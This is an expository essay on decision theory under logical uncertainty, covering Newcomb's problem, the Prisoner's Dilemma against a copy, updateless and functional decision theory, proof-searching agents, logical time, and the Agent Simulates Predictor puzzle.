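# Thinking longer versus keeping logical control: the timing of decisions under logical uncertainty

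## Predictors, programs and facts not yet computed

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Part of it concerns agents that other reasoners try to predict. A predictor is any reasoner whose action depends on what it concludes about the agent's decision, such as a rival in a negotiation or a program that reads another program's code. Because the predictor acts on its conclusion, the agent's decision has influence through that conclusion as well as through its physical effects. Writers on the subject call the first kind of influence logical control. An agent that wants to keep logical control has a reason to decide early, because once it has worked out what the predictor will do, it can only respond. But it also has a reason to keep thinking, because longer thought tends to produce better decisions.

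*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the conflict with a game from a forum post by Slepnev. A person and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise neither gets anything. The machine can simulate the person perfectly. The person knows this and expects the machine to predict any number and write the difference between it and 10, so the person writes 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1. If the machine had committed to 5 without simulating the person, and the person had known that, the person's best choice would have been 5, and the machine would have received $5 instead of $1. But against someone who always writes 8, committing to 5 leaves both players with nothing, while a machine that simulated the person would write 2 and get $2.

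### Newcomb's problem

Most of the literature on predictors starts from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already made its forecast and left. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which 99% of the predictor's past forecasts were right.

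Causal decision theorists take both boxes because they rank acts by what the acts would cause, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the closed box. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) sets out the four cases. If the closed box is full, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Whatever probability the agent gives to the box being full, the expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher, as long as the agent uses the same probability for both acts.

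Evidential decision theorists take one box because they rank acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. Learning that one had one-boxed makes a full box 99% likely, for an expected $990,000, while learning that one had two-boxed makes it 1% likely, for an expected $11,000. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference between the two ways of supposing something with a pair of sentences. The first is that if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, which is what one would conclude on learning that Oswald was not the shooter. The second is that if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, somebody else would have, which is a much more doubtful claim about how events would have unfolded.

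The evidential rule goes wrong where an act is a mere symptom. Suppose that smoking does no harm, but that a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Taking up smoking would be bad news about one's arteries, so an evidential reasoner abstains, although abstaining protects nobody. (Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who knows its own inclinations well enough has already had the bad news and may as well smoke. The same defence leads to two-boxing.)

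Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and so get the million, and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In their functional decision theory, an agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so does the other. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so when the agent imagines the function returning "one box", it must imagine the forecast changing to match. The lesion contains no such model, so the agent treats its presence or absence as fixed when imagining smoking, and chooses to smoke.

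Causal theorists answer that a predictor who pays people for one-boxing is paying them to be irrational, much as if it had offered a million dollars for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the choice, not to the reasoning behind it, so any agent can collect the money by predictably taking one box. This answers the charge of unfairness, but a causal theorist can grant that it pays to be a one-boxer and still deny that one-boxing is the right act once the box is sealed. The two sides don't disagree about what to do before then. Yudkowsky points out that a causal reasoner who could bind itself irrevocably before the predictor looked would bind itself to one box, since the binding would cause the box to be full.

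### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem too. Two players each cooperate or defect without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein use the following payoffs, with the agent's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

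Defecting earns one more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the agent assigns a fixed probability *p* to the other player cooperating, cooperation is worth 2*p* and defection is worth 2*p* + 1.

If the other player is an exact copy of the agent, running the same deterministic program on the same input, their moves must match. The only possible results are then 2 each or 1 each. A causal reasoner still defects, because neither player's move causes the other's, so both copies get 1. A functional reasoner asks what the shared program should return, answers "cooperate", and gets 2.

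Cooperation can be the better choice even if the copy is imperfect. Suppose the other player matches the agent's move with probability *m*, and the agent believes this holds whichever move it makes. Cooperation is worth 2*m*, and defection is worth *m* + 3(1 − *m*), or 3 − 2*m*, so cooperation is worth more when *m* is above three quarters. At 90%, the figure Soares and Fallenstein mention, cooperation is worth 1.8 and defection 1.2.

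They also use the copy to show how much the timing of a choice matters. A causal reasoner that can rewrite its own code will turn itself into a cooperator if it gets the chance before somebody copies it, because the copy will inherit the change. If the chance comes after the copying, it leaves its code alone and defects, because changing one program no longer affects the other. It wants the same things at both times, but after the copying it no longer counts its twin's behavior as depending on its choice.

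### Logical uncertainty

Functional decision theory lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason from logically impossible premises. A function that returns "one box" on some input does so of logical necessity, so asking what would follow if it returned "two boxes" means reasoning from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares, who invented the theory, call this its main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They are somewhat reassured that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures before anyone knows whether they are true.

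Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed. For example, anyone who knows the definition of pi has all the information needed to work out whether its trillionth digit is odd or even. A person who has not run the calculation or looked up the result still does not know the answer, and even odds seem reasonable.

Standard probability theory does not allow those even odds. It gives every logical truth probability 1 and forbids a statement to be more probable than anything it entails. Suppose an agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi. If the digit is even, that follows from what the agent is certain of, so the agent must give it probability 1. If the digit is odd, the agent must give the statement that it is even probability 0. The theory requires this even if the agent has not had time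 to compute the digit, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives an example of how badly the standard theory fits common sense. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a very hard logic puzzle within seconds, but he has accidentally left a note with the answer within Watson's reach. It is clearly reasonable for Watson to look at the note, yet according to the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so looking takes a little effort and gains him nothing.

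Dropping the offending rules would allow an agent to think "sunny and windy" more probable than "sunny". Elga and Rayo show that an agent also can't be required to respect only the obvious entailments. Suppose *A*₁ obviously entails *A*₂, *A*₂ obviously entails *A*₃, and so on up to *A*ₙ. An agent that respects every step has q(*A*₁) ≤ q(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ q(*A*ₙ), where q is its degree of belief. It therefore respects the entailment from *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, which may be a theorem with a very long proof.

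Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add a limit that comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem: no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A reasoner might start from an inconsistent assignment and condition on each theorem as it proves it, but in general its beliefs then swing about instead of settling. (Logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them the longer they run, are an attempt to do better.)

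More computing power reduces the problem but does not remove it. Demski and Garrabrant study agents that are themselves computations inside the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so even if it knew the laws of physics and the starting conditions exactly, it could work out only some of what follows from them. The rest includes the behaviour of other reasoners as large as itself. Brute force does not help there, because if two programs each try to predict the other by running it, every simulation contains another and neither program finishes.

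An agent's own decision is one of the things it should not know too soon. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own source code would know what it was going to do, so it would give probability 0 to all its other options. It could not evaluate those options evidentially, because a conditional expectation given an event of probability 0 requires dividing by zero. Some ignorance about one's own output therefore seems necessary for deliberation, but it is not sufficient. An agent that is nearly sure it will turn left might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and turn left every time for that bad reason.

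A prediction can also be a logical fact. If the predictor is a program, and the agent knows the program and its input, the prediction is as settled as a digit of pi. The agent is uncertain about the prediction only until it does the computation.

### From acts to policies

Wei Dai combined these ideas in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of this literature first appeared. The agent is a program *S* that receives a string *X*, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string *Y*. The world is a larger program that runs *S* somewhere inside it, or a list of such programs if the agent does not know which one it inhabits. The consequences of choosing *Y* are how those programs would run if *S*, given *X*, returned *Y*. Every program that calls *S* on that input receives *Y*, and so does every program that calls a differently written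 routine with the same outputs. The agent generally cannot work out all these consequences with certainty, so Dai had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" estimate them. Dai presented this subroutine as a placeholder for a theory of logical uncertainty that nobody had.

Seen this way, an agent has more to choose than a single act. A policy is a rule, possibly itself a program, that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe or compute. In Newcomb's problem as stated above the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, so act and policy come to the same thing. They come apart in a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives the agent $1,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. (Nesov's prize was $10,000, and he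 had the sides of the coin the other way round.)

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Then the coin lands heads. An agent that revises its beliefs in the usual way now knows that the $1,000 belongs to a branch that did not happen, and sees only a request for $100. It refuses, and because the predictor could tell that it would, it gets nothing on tails either.

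Causal and evidential reasoners both refuse to pay at this point, but both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. In the version described in *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki article, the predictor works from a detailed scan of the agent. A causal reasoner will commit to paying only before the scan, while the commitment can still cause the scanned copy to pay. An evidential reasoner will commit at any time before it learns how the coin fell, provided it regards its own choice as good evidence about the copy's.

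An updateless agent pays without needing such an appointment, because it chooses the policy that looks best from an earlier state of belief, its prior, and follows that policy whatever it learns later. Its actions can still depend on evidence. In an example from Dai, an agent forecasts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The policy that scores best by the prior is to report the share of red among the balls that remain, so after one red ball the agent says 4/9, as an agent that updates would. The two kinds of agent act differently only when what the agent would do in one situation affects how well it does in another.

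Many people find it absurd to pay $100 for a prize they know they have not won, and the same resistance appears when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, accepts that nearly everyone who takes one box in this version gets the million, but maintains that their choice is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case of Derek Parfit's, in which a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the traveller really will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with the traveller's life in place of the million, yet many people feel that the traveller should pay. The comparison weakens the appeal to intuition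 on both sides, since gratitude and promise-keeping may explain the intuition that the traveller should pay.

A commenter on Nesov's post raised a more practical worry, that one might just as easily meet a being that rewards people who would refuse to pay. Suppose this being gives refusers $1,000, and the agent's prior puts probability *p* on meeting it and 1 − *p* on meeting the coin-tosser. The expected value of paying is then $450(1 − *p*) and that of refusing is $1,000*p*, so paying is the better policy when *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%. How well an updateless agent does therefore depends on how sensible its prior is.

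Dai's original rule, now known as UDT 1.0, still picks one act at a time. Having observed *x*, the agent chooses the act *a* with the highest value of E[*U* | *S*(*x*) = *a*], where *U* is its utility and the expectation comes from the prior, without conditioning on *x* having occurred. This rule handles the counterfactual mugging but fails in an example from the LessWrong article, in which an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenters also simulate what it would have chosen had the coin fallen the other way, and they pay nothing if the two choices differ. Let *q* be the agent's probability that its counterpart takes the $20, and suppose that it treats *q* as unaffected by its own choice. Asking for $20 is worth 20*q* and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*), so if *q* is below one third, it asks for $10. Its counterpart reasons the same way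 and also asks for $10, as the agent thought likely. Dai had assumed, in a passage that the forum post *UDT1.01* quotes, that the best overall strategy would somehow result from the best local choices, because the agent accounts for the logical correlation between its instances.

His repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent compare whole policies. Of the four policies here, always taking $20 yields $20, always taking $10 yields $10, and the two mixed policies yield nothing, so the agent adopts the first before looking at the coin. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule in two steps. The agent first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one, *f*\*. When an input *X* arrives, it returns *f*\*(*X*). The computationally demanding first step doesn't use *X*, so the agent can finish it before observing anything.

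An agent can choose its whole policy early only if it can search through the possible policies at all. With two acts and twenty possible observations, there are 2²⁰ policies, more than a million. Demski and Garrabrant find it odd to leave this much larger search to the earlier, less capable self. That self must also have foreseen every situation that might arise.

The prior is harder to specify than it seems from the coin example. The agent could not have known the result before the toss, so that is a natural moment from which to judge policies, but there is no such moment for its beliefs about mathematics. To judge that paying on heads leads the predictor to pay on tails, the agent must already have reasoned about the predictor's program, and each further step of reasoning changes the beliefs it uses to choose. If the predictor used the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of a coin,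 the agent would remain ignorant of the result only as long as it chose not to compute it.

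## What logical control is, and what it means to decide earlier

Logical control is the influence an agent has through other reasoners' conclusions about its decision. An agent has it only if two conditions hold. First, the other reasoner's conclusion must depend on the agent's decision procedure, so that a procedure with a different output would have led to a different conclusion. Second, the agent must not yet treat that conclusion as fixed when it compares its options. An agent can therefore lose logical control by coming to treat the conclusion as fixed, even if the other reasoner doesn't change.

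The agent's choice matches the forecast of Newcomb's predictor because the agent and the predictor work out the same thing, as the two calculators do. This logical control differs from physical causation because no signal travels from the choice back to the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation subjunctive dependence, and say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. A possible error in either system, such as a cosmic ray striking a circuit, weakens the link but does not destroy it.

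Mere correlation, such as that between smoking and the lesion, is also different from logical control. A causal reasoner would bind itself to taking one box before the forecast. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that it would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because that would not improve its chances of survival.

A binding commitment affects a prediction causally, so it must be made before the predictor examines the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that if the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner has no reason to commit itself later. Logical control has no such deadline and needs no public act. If the predictor can work out from the DNA what the agent's decision procedure will return, the procedure influences the forecast by returning "one box" decades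 later.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish this idea from another argument for taking one box. If a causal reasoner thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a simulation run by the predictor, one-boxing is better in expectation by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. This reasoner believes its decision affects either the forecast or the real choice, depending on which copy it is, whereas an agent with logical control regards its decision as settling both.

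### How a program can influence a constant

If the forecast follows from the predictor's code, it is hard to see what the agent can still influence. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, made this puzzle precise with two programs. The program agent() returns 1 for one box or 2 for both, and world() runs agent() and returns the agent's payoff. Neither program takes any input, so the code of each completely determines its output.

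The agent can read both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U", and returns the A that goes with the largest U it found. In Newcomb's problem, it easily proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies $1,000, so it returns 1.

One of those two statements has a false premise, since agent() does not return 2. Logicians count an if-then statement with a false premise as true whatever its second half, but the agent still cannot prove contradictory payoffs for the option it rejects, provided the axioms of arithmetic are consistent and it has room for a few extra proof steps. Suppose it proved that returning 2 yields $1,000 and also that returning 2 yields $2,000. Returning 2 would then imply a contradiction, from which anything follows, including a payoff of a billion dollars.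 The agent would prove that too and return 2. The premise would then be true, so the axioms would be inconsistent. With consistent axioms, therefore, the agent never proves that its unchosen options are impossible, and the one statement it acts on is true because the agent acts on it.

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, extended the example to a predictor whose code looks nothing like the agent's. Call the predictor's program agent2(), and suppose that it provably returns the same number as agent(). The payoff is then

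world() = ($1,000,000 if agent2() = 1, otherwise 0) + ($1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0).

An agent that looked only for copies of its own code would find the second term and miss the first, but one that searches for proofs can discover the connection for itself. Before it decides, it usually cannot infer whether "agent() = 1" is true, but it can make the statement true, along with everything that follows from it. Nesov called this ambient control, because the agent exerts it from no particular place.

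The same formula shows how the agent loses control. If it has established what agent2() returns and holds that number fixed, only the second term still varies with its choice, so it takes both boxes.

Knowing its own decision too soon would also harm the agent. If it proved that it would not return 2, it could then prove that returning 2 yields any payoff at all, and it might find such a proof early enough to be misled. A common safeguard, called "playing chicken with the universe", is to have the agent take any action it proves it won't take. If the proof system is consistent, no such proof can then exist. According to *New report* (2014), which announced Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), this is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour in a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs.

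### Logical time

Whether an agent still has logical control depends on what it has worked out so far. *Logical Time* (Demski, 2018) describes this using an informal ordering of computations, called logical time, in which one computation comes later than another if its result depends on the other's. Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines the next several moves, loses the imagined game, and leaves the bishop alone. The real game is logically later than the imagined one because it depends on how the imagined one ended, even though nobody played the imagined game on the board.

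Demski's other example is Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller in the desert who must convince a driver that he will pay on reaching the city. In Demski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. Ekman judges from experience, which is a good guide because the traveller's mind resembles others Ekman has encountered. A general fact about how facial expressions relate to behaviour lies early in logical time, and it connects Ekman's verdict with what the traveller will do.

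A commenter on the post recalled the story that first suggested the term. Ekman has already caught the traveller lying, and the traveller wants a second chance. Repeating the promise won't help, since he is the same person who had to lie a moment ago. He has to show that he has learned from the fate of logically earlier travellers, who died in the desert after meeting an Ekman who had himself learned from being cheated. He must also show that he won't reason his way out of paying during the drive, because thinking also moves him later in logical time. The decision to pay comes at the end of the drive by the clock, but he needs to have finished making it, in logical time, before he gets into the car.

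*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a forum post on programs that read each other's code, points out that game theorists call two moves simultaneous when neither player knows the other's move at the time of choosing. One player may choose on Monday and the other on Friday. Logical time departs further from clock time, because a forecast made on Monday can be logically later than a choice made on Friday if the forecaster got it by working through that choice in advance.

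A predictor's conclusion depends on what it predicts, so it tries to be later than whatever it predicts. Two agents that try to predict each other are therefore competing to be later, which Demski notes is not always wise. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who has worked out that the other will go straight has no better option than to swerve. It is better to be the earlier driver, whose choice the other takes as given. The earlier driver gives up information about the other's choice but gains logical control over it.

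Demski warns readers not to take logical time too seriously and does not want anyone to define it formally, except as part of a formal theory of what depends on what in logic. Such a theory would be enough on its own, and the talk of time "adds nothing, formally". The lack of a formal definition also matters in practice. The commenter who told the hitchhiker story noted that the traveller's problem might be easy if he and Ekman shared a notion of logical time, because the traveller could then prove how late he was, much as one proves that one remembers a past event. But agents may have no incentive to share one, or no way to.

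### Longer proofs and stronger axioms

One way to picture logical time is with a program that proves every theorem in order of proof length. The logical time of a fact is the moment the program proves it. A reasoner that searches longer proofs is later than one that stops sooner. A reasoner can also be later because it has stronger axioms, which often let it prove the same fact in fewer steps, and let it prove some facts that a reasoner with weaker axioms never will. A reasoner can be later in one of these ways without being later in the other.

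*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a case in which the predictor can search longer proofs but the agent uses stronger axioms. The predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and fills the closed box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent searches proofs up to a length *N* in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true. The agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

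The agent's axioms imply that the predictor makes no mistakes. They also imply that it will miss nothing, because the agent stops after finitely many steps and every step can be verified in Peano arithmetic. There is therefore a short ZFC proof that the agent one-boxes exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The length of this proof grows only logarithmically with *N*. The agent concludes that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box, which contains the $1,000,000.

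If the two sides swap methods, the agent can search longer proofs and the predictor has the stronger axioms. The agent can now follow the predictor's whole search, but Peano arithmetic can't show that ZFC is reliable. The agent therefore treats the forecast as an earlier fact it cannot influence, and takes both boxes. The predictor proves that the agent will do this and leaves the closed box empty. This is one form of Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction before choosing. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains the same pair of results without length limits by giving both sides imaginary devices that answer questions no program can settle. The side with weaker axioms gets the more powerful device.

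Demski attributes the agent's failure to the fact that being later has two dimensions, proof length and strength. The agent is later in proof length and the predictor is later in strength, which creates a loop between them that the agent cannot detect using its own logic. An outside observer can see that the agent would do better to act as if it controlled the forecast.

Logical inductors reduce the two dimensions to one. As an inductor runs, it learns to predict what would follow from stronger axioms, so more time has roughly the same effect as stronger axioms.

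An early reasoner may still be able to predict a later one. If an agent with a great deal of computing power eventually settles into a reliable pattern of decisions, an inductor at a much earlier stage can learn that pattern from what similar agents do in similar situations. Its forecast could be wrong, as could any forecast made without running the computation. Strong axioms carry a comparable risk, since an axiom added to shorten proofs may turn out to be inconsistent with the rest.

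The loss of accuracy may not matter much to the agent. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Against it, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and a policy of two-boxing $251,000. With these prizes, one-boxing is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. A rough early forecast can therefore give the agent almost as strong a reason to care about the predictor's conclusion as a perfect forecast would.

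### Loops of mutual prediction

When two agents predict each other, each seems to decide after the other, which is not a consistent ordering. Traditional game theory has the same problem because in a Nash equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing only its own strategy, each player's choice is a response to the other's, as if each came second. Demski leaves open whether logical time can really loop or whether the models of game theory are flawed.

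Programs that read each other's code can try to form such a loop. If each runs the other, neither finishes. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes programs that search for proofs instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots each find this proof about the other, so both cooperate. The loop is stable because following it around from "both cooperate" leads back to "both cooperate".

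ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. Against a copy of itself the loop is unstable, because a proof of cooperation would make it defect. The proof search fails and both copies cooperate, so "ContrarianBot cooperates with itself" is true, but ContrarianBot cannot prove it. Letting the predicting device answer at random also handles unstable loops, but then the agent learns nothing from the answer. So loops need not lead to contradiction, but no predictor can always be right about every program.

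Even stable loops pose a problem, because there can be several of them. RaifBot, a mirror image of FairBot, defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. It defects against its own copy, although it might seem more generous than FairBot. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-fulfilling here, and the result depends on which one the programs try to prove.

Demski's reply to the worry about ordering depends on early forecasts being fallible. Two inductors can predict each other well from smaller cases, so neither has to wait for the other's finished decision before making its forecast. The late decision always adds a little information that the early forecast lacked, so the forecast really does come earlier and the loop is only approximate. This answers the worry for reasoners that learn from examples, but not for idealized ones that prove exact facts about each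 other.

### Reasoning from a mathematical falsehood

Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more basic objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their theory doesn't explain what would follow if a fixed function returned something else, and Schwarz doubts that mathematical practice can supply the explanation. Mathematicians do reason from false suppositions, but only to derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. By their standards, the false supposition that the function returned "two boxes" would imply anything, including both that the closed box is empty and that it holds a million dollars.

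Schwarz adds two further worries. First, if an agent supposes the falsehood while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic, its beliefs violate the laws of probability, because the statements it is certain of together rule the falsehood out. Second, it is unclear what the agent should hold fixed. If the function returned something different in this problem, it might do so in other problems too, and the agent might then choose an act here because of its benefits in those other problems.

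Slepnev's agent is a partial reply. It can reason from false premises because it can't prove that they are false, and in Newcomb's problem the proofs it needs are short and give the intended answer. But a commenter on Slepnev's post showed that this does not extend easily from proofs to probabilities. Suppose world() pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2, and the agent uses a module that assigns 99% probability to the statements that returning 1 pays 1 and that returning 2 pays 5. The agent returns 2 and misses out on 995. Both of the module's statements are then true, but the one about returning 1 is true only because the agent did not return 1. Checking that the module's statements are true is therefore not enough, and there must be a further standard for what counts as a good answer about an option the agent rejects.

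One candidate was Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that *B* is a genuine consequence of supposing *A* if "*A* implies *B*" has a much shorter proof than "*A* implies not-*B*". *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with an agent that has two actions. Action 1 gives 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. Action 2 gives 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 gives 10. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, it seems clear that action 1 would have given 10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1 it gets 0, and does not prove that it gets 10.

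The proof starts from the supposition that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Peano arithmetic must then be consistent. The agent's search must also have succeeded, so Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10. By retracing the search, it also proves that the agent takes action 1, so it cannot refute the supposition. Peano arithmetic together with the supposition therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this, so the supposition is false.

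The logic is valid, but it runs backwards, from the action to the successful search that would have caused it. When people imagine acting differently, they usually keep the causes of the action fixed and change only its effects. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a repaired conjecture, which another counterexample refuted. *Counterfactual Induction* does use proof length to assign definite values to statements in impossible worlds, but it accepts Schwarz's point about probability. In its system, the value of "one of these mutually exclusive events will happen" can be less than the sum of the events' separate values.

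Schwarz suggested that the agent could avoid the falsehood by supposing instead that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is a contingent matter. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision procedure returns one box" can refer to whichever procedure the agent turns out to have, and different procedures return different things. On this reading, the theory still recommends one-boxing and smoking, and the agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. The problem returns only for agents that are certain which function they run. Few people are certain of this, but a program with access to its own source code might be.

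Kocurek argues that the laws of probability can still hold for those agents. When someone supposes an impossibility, the words in the supposition can take on a non-standard meaning, while the theorist describing that person's beliefs keeps using "not" and "and" in the standard way. The theorist's probabilities then add up as they should. Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, grants that this account is incomplete because it does not determine which reinterpretations are reasonable.

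Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, rejects the demand for one correct procedure. Probability theory made progress by leaving people's starting beliefs up to them and requiring only that their beliefs fit together, and Demski wants to treat suppositions about one's own acts the same way. One requirement is that if the agent expects *A* when it supposes that it does *B*, and it then does *B*, *A* must come true. This lets experience refute a bad supposition, but only about an act the agent performs, and the requirement still permits two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Demski therefore wants stronger requirements, under which an agent that gets good feedback learns to expect the same things when it supposes an act as it would on learning that it had performed the act. Otherwise, someone could sell the agent a set of bets sure to lose. Demski had not yet constructed a theory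 that meets these requirements.

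## When the agent can work out the prediction

In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor reasons from knowing which decision theory the agent follows and roughly how powerful the agent is, without simulating it. The agent follows Dai's updateless theory and can simulate the predictor in full. Drescher distilled the puzzle from variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dai and others had been discussing.

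The agent can deduce the prediction by simulating the predictor's code, so it gives that prediction probability 1. Supposing that it takes one box or both does not change this probability. With the prediction fixed, two boxes are worth $1,000 more than one, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out without knowing the simulation's result, because the agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation might have taken one box, for reasons the predictor could follow, and got $1,000,000.

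The same updateless agent takes one box even when both are transparent, because it sets aside what it sees when choosing its policy. But it uses every mathematical fact it can derive, and in Drescher's puzzle the contents of the box are a mathematical fact.

### Slepnev's version with programs

In May 2011 Slepnev turned the puzzle into a pair of programs. The agent resembles the one in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. It searches proofs up to some length *M*, and the predictor searches proofs up to a much smaller length *N*. If the predictor finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills or empties the closed box accordingly. The predictor also has an axiom that the agent lacks, that the agent's proof system is consistent.

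The predictor can then reason as follows. *M* is large enough for the agent to retrace the predictor's whole search, so the agent will prove that the closed box holds some amount *X*, either nothing or $1,000,000. It will also prove that one-boxing pays *X* and that two-boxing pays *X* + $1,000. If the agent still takes one box, it must also have proved that one-boxing pays more than *X* + $1,000. It would then have proved two different payoffs for an action it actually takes, so its proof system would be inconsistent. The predictor's extra axiom rules that out, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can make this argument without knowing *X* or running the agent's long search, which is why the argument can fit within *N*.

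Slepnev's description did not say what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. When a reader asked, Slepnev supposed that it would leave the closed box empty. On that reading, removing the predictor's extra axiom doesn't help the agent, because the predictor could no longer prove what the agent will do and would leave the box empty for that reason instead.

Giving the agent a matching axiom, that the predictor's system is consistent, would make both systems inconsistent. If the agent's system contained a contradiction, the predictor's system could prove that it did by checking the proof. The predictor's system has an axiom that the agent's system is consistent, so it would then be inconsistent too. The agent's system can prove this implication. Combined with its axiom that the predictor's system is consistent, this would let it prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent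 system can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The agent's mistake is easier to see in the version where the agent uses Peano arithmetic and the predictor uses ZFC. The agent proves that taking one box pays nothing, and it does not prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000. The statement it proves is vacuously true because the agent does not take one box, but the agent rejects that option because it proved the statement. The agent's choice is partly defensible, since it has no proof that the predictor's axioms are reliable and so cannot show that the prediction would have matched a different choice.

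### The argument in premises

The puzzle depends on the following premises.

1. The agent works out the prediction before it chooses.
2. Once it has worked out the prediction, the agent holds it fixed when comparing its options.
3. With the prediction held fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
4. The agent takes whichever option does best in that comparison.
5. The predictor can establish all this by general reasoning, without running the agent.
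6. The predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the agent to take both.
7. If an agent gets less than a different agent would have got in its place, it has a worse way of deciding.

The first four premises imply that the agent takes both boxes, and the next two imply that it gets only $1,000. The last premise makes this a criticism of the agent. Premise 3 is simple arithmetic and premise 6 is part of the puzzle's description, so the disagreements are about the others. For example, premise 4 is false of an agent that uses policy selection, which means choosing a policy after brief thought and letting the policy use later results. That agent's final act follows from the policy rather than from a fresh comparison.

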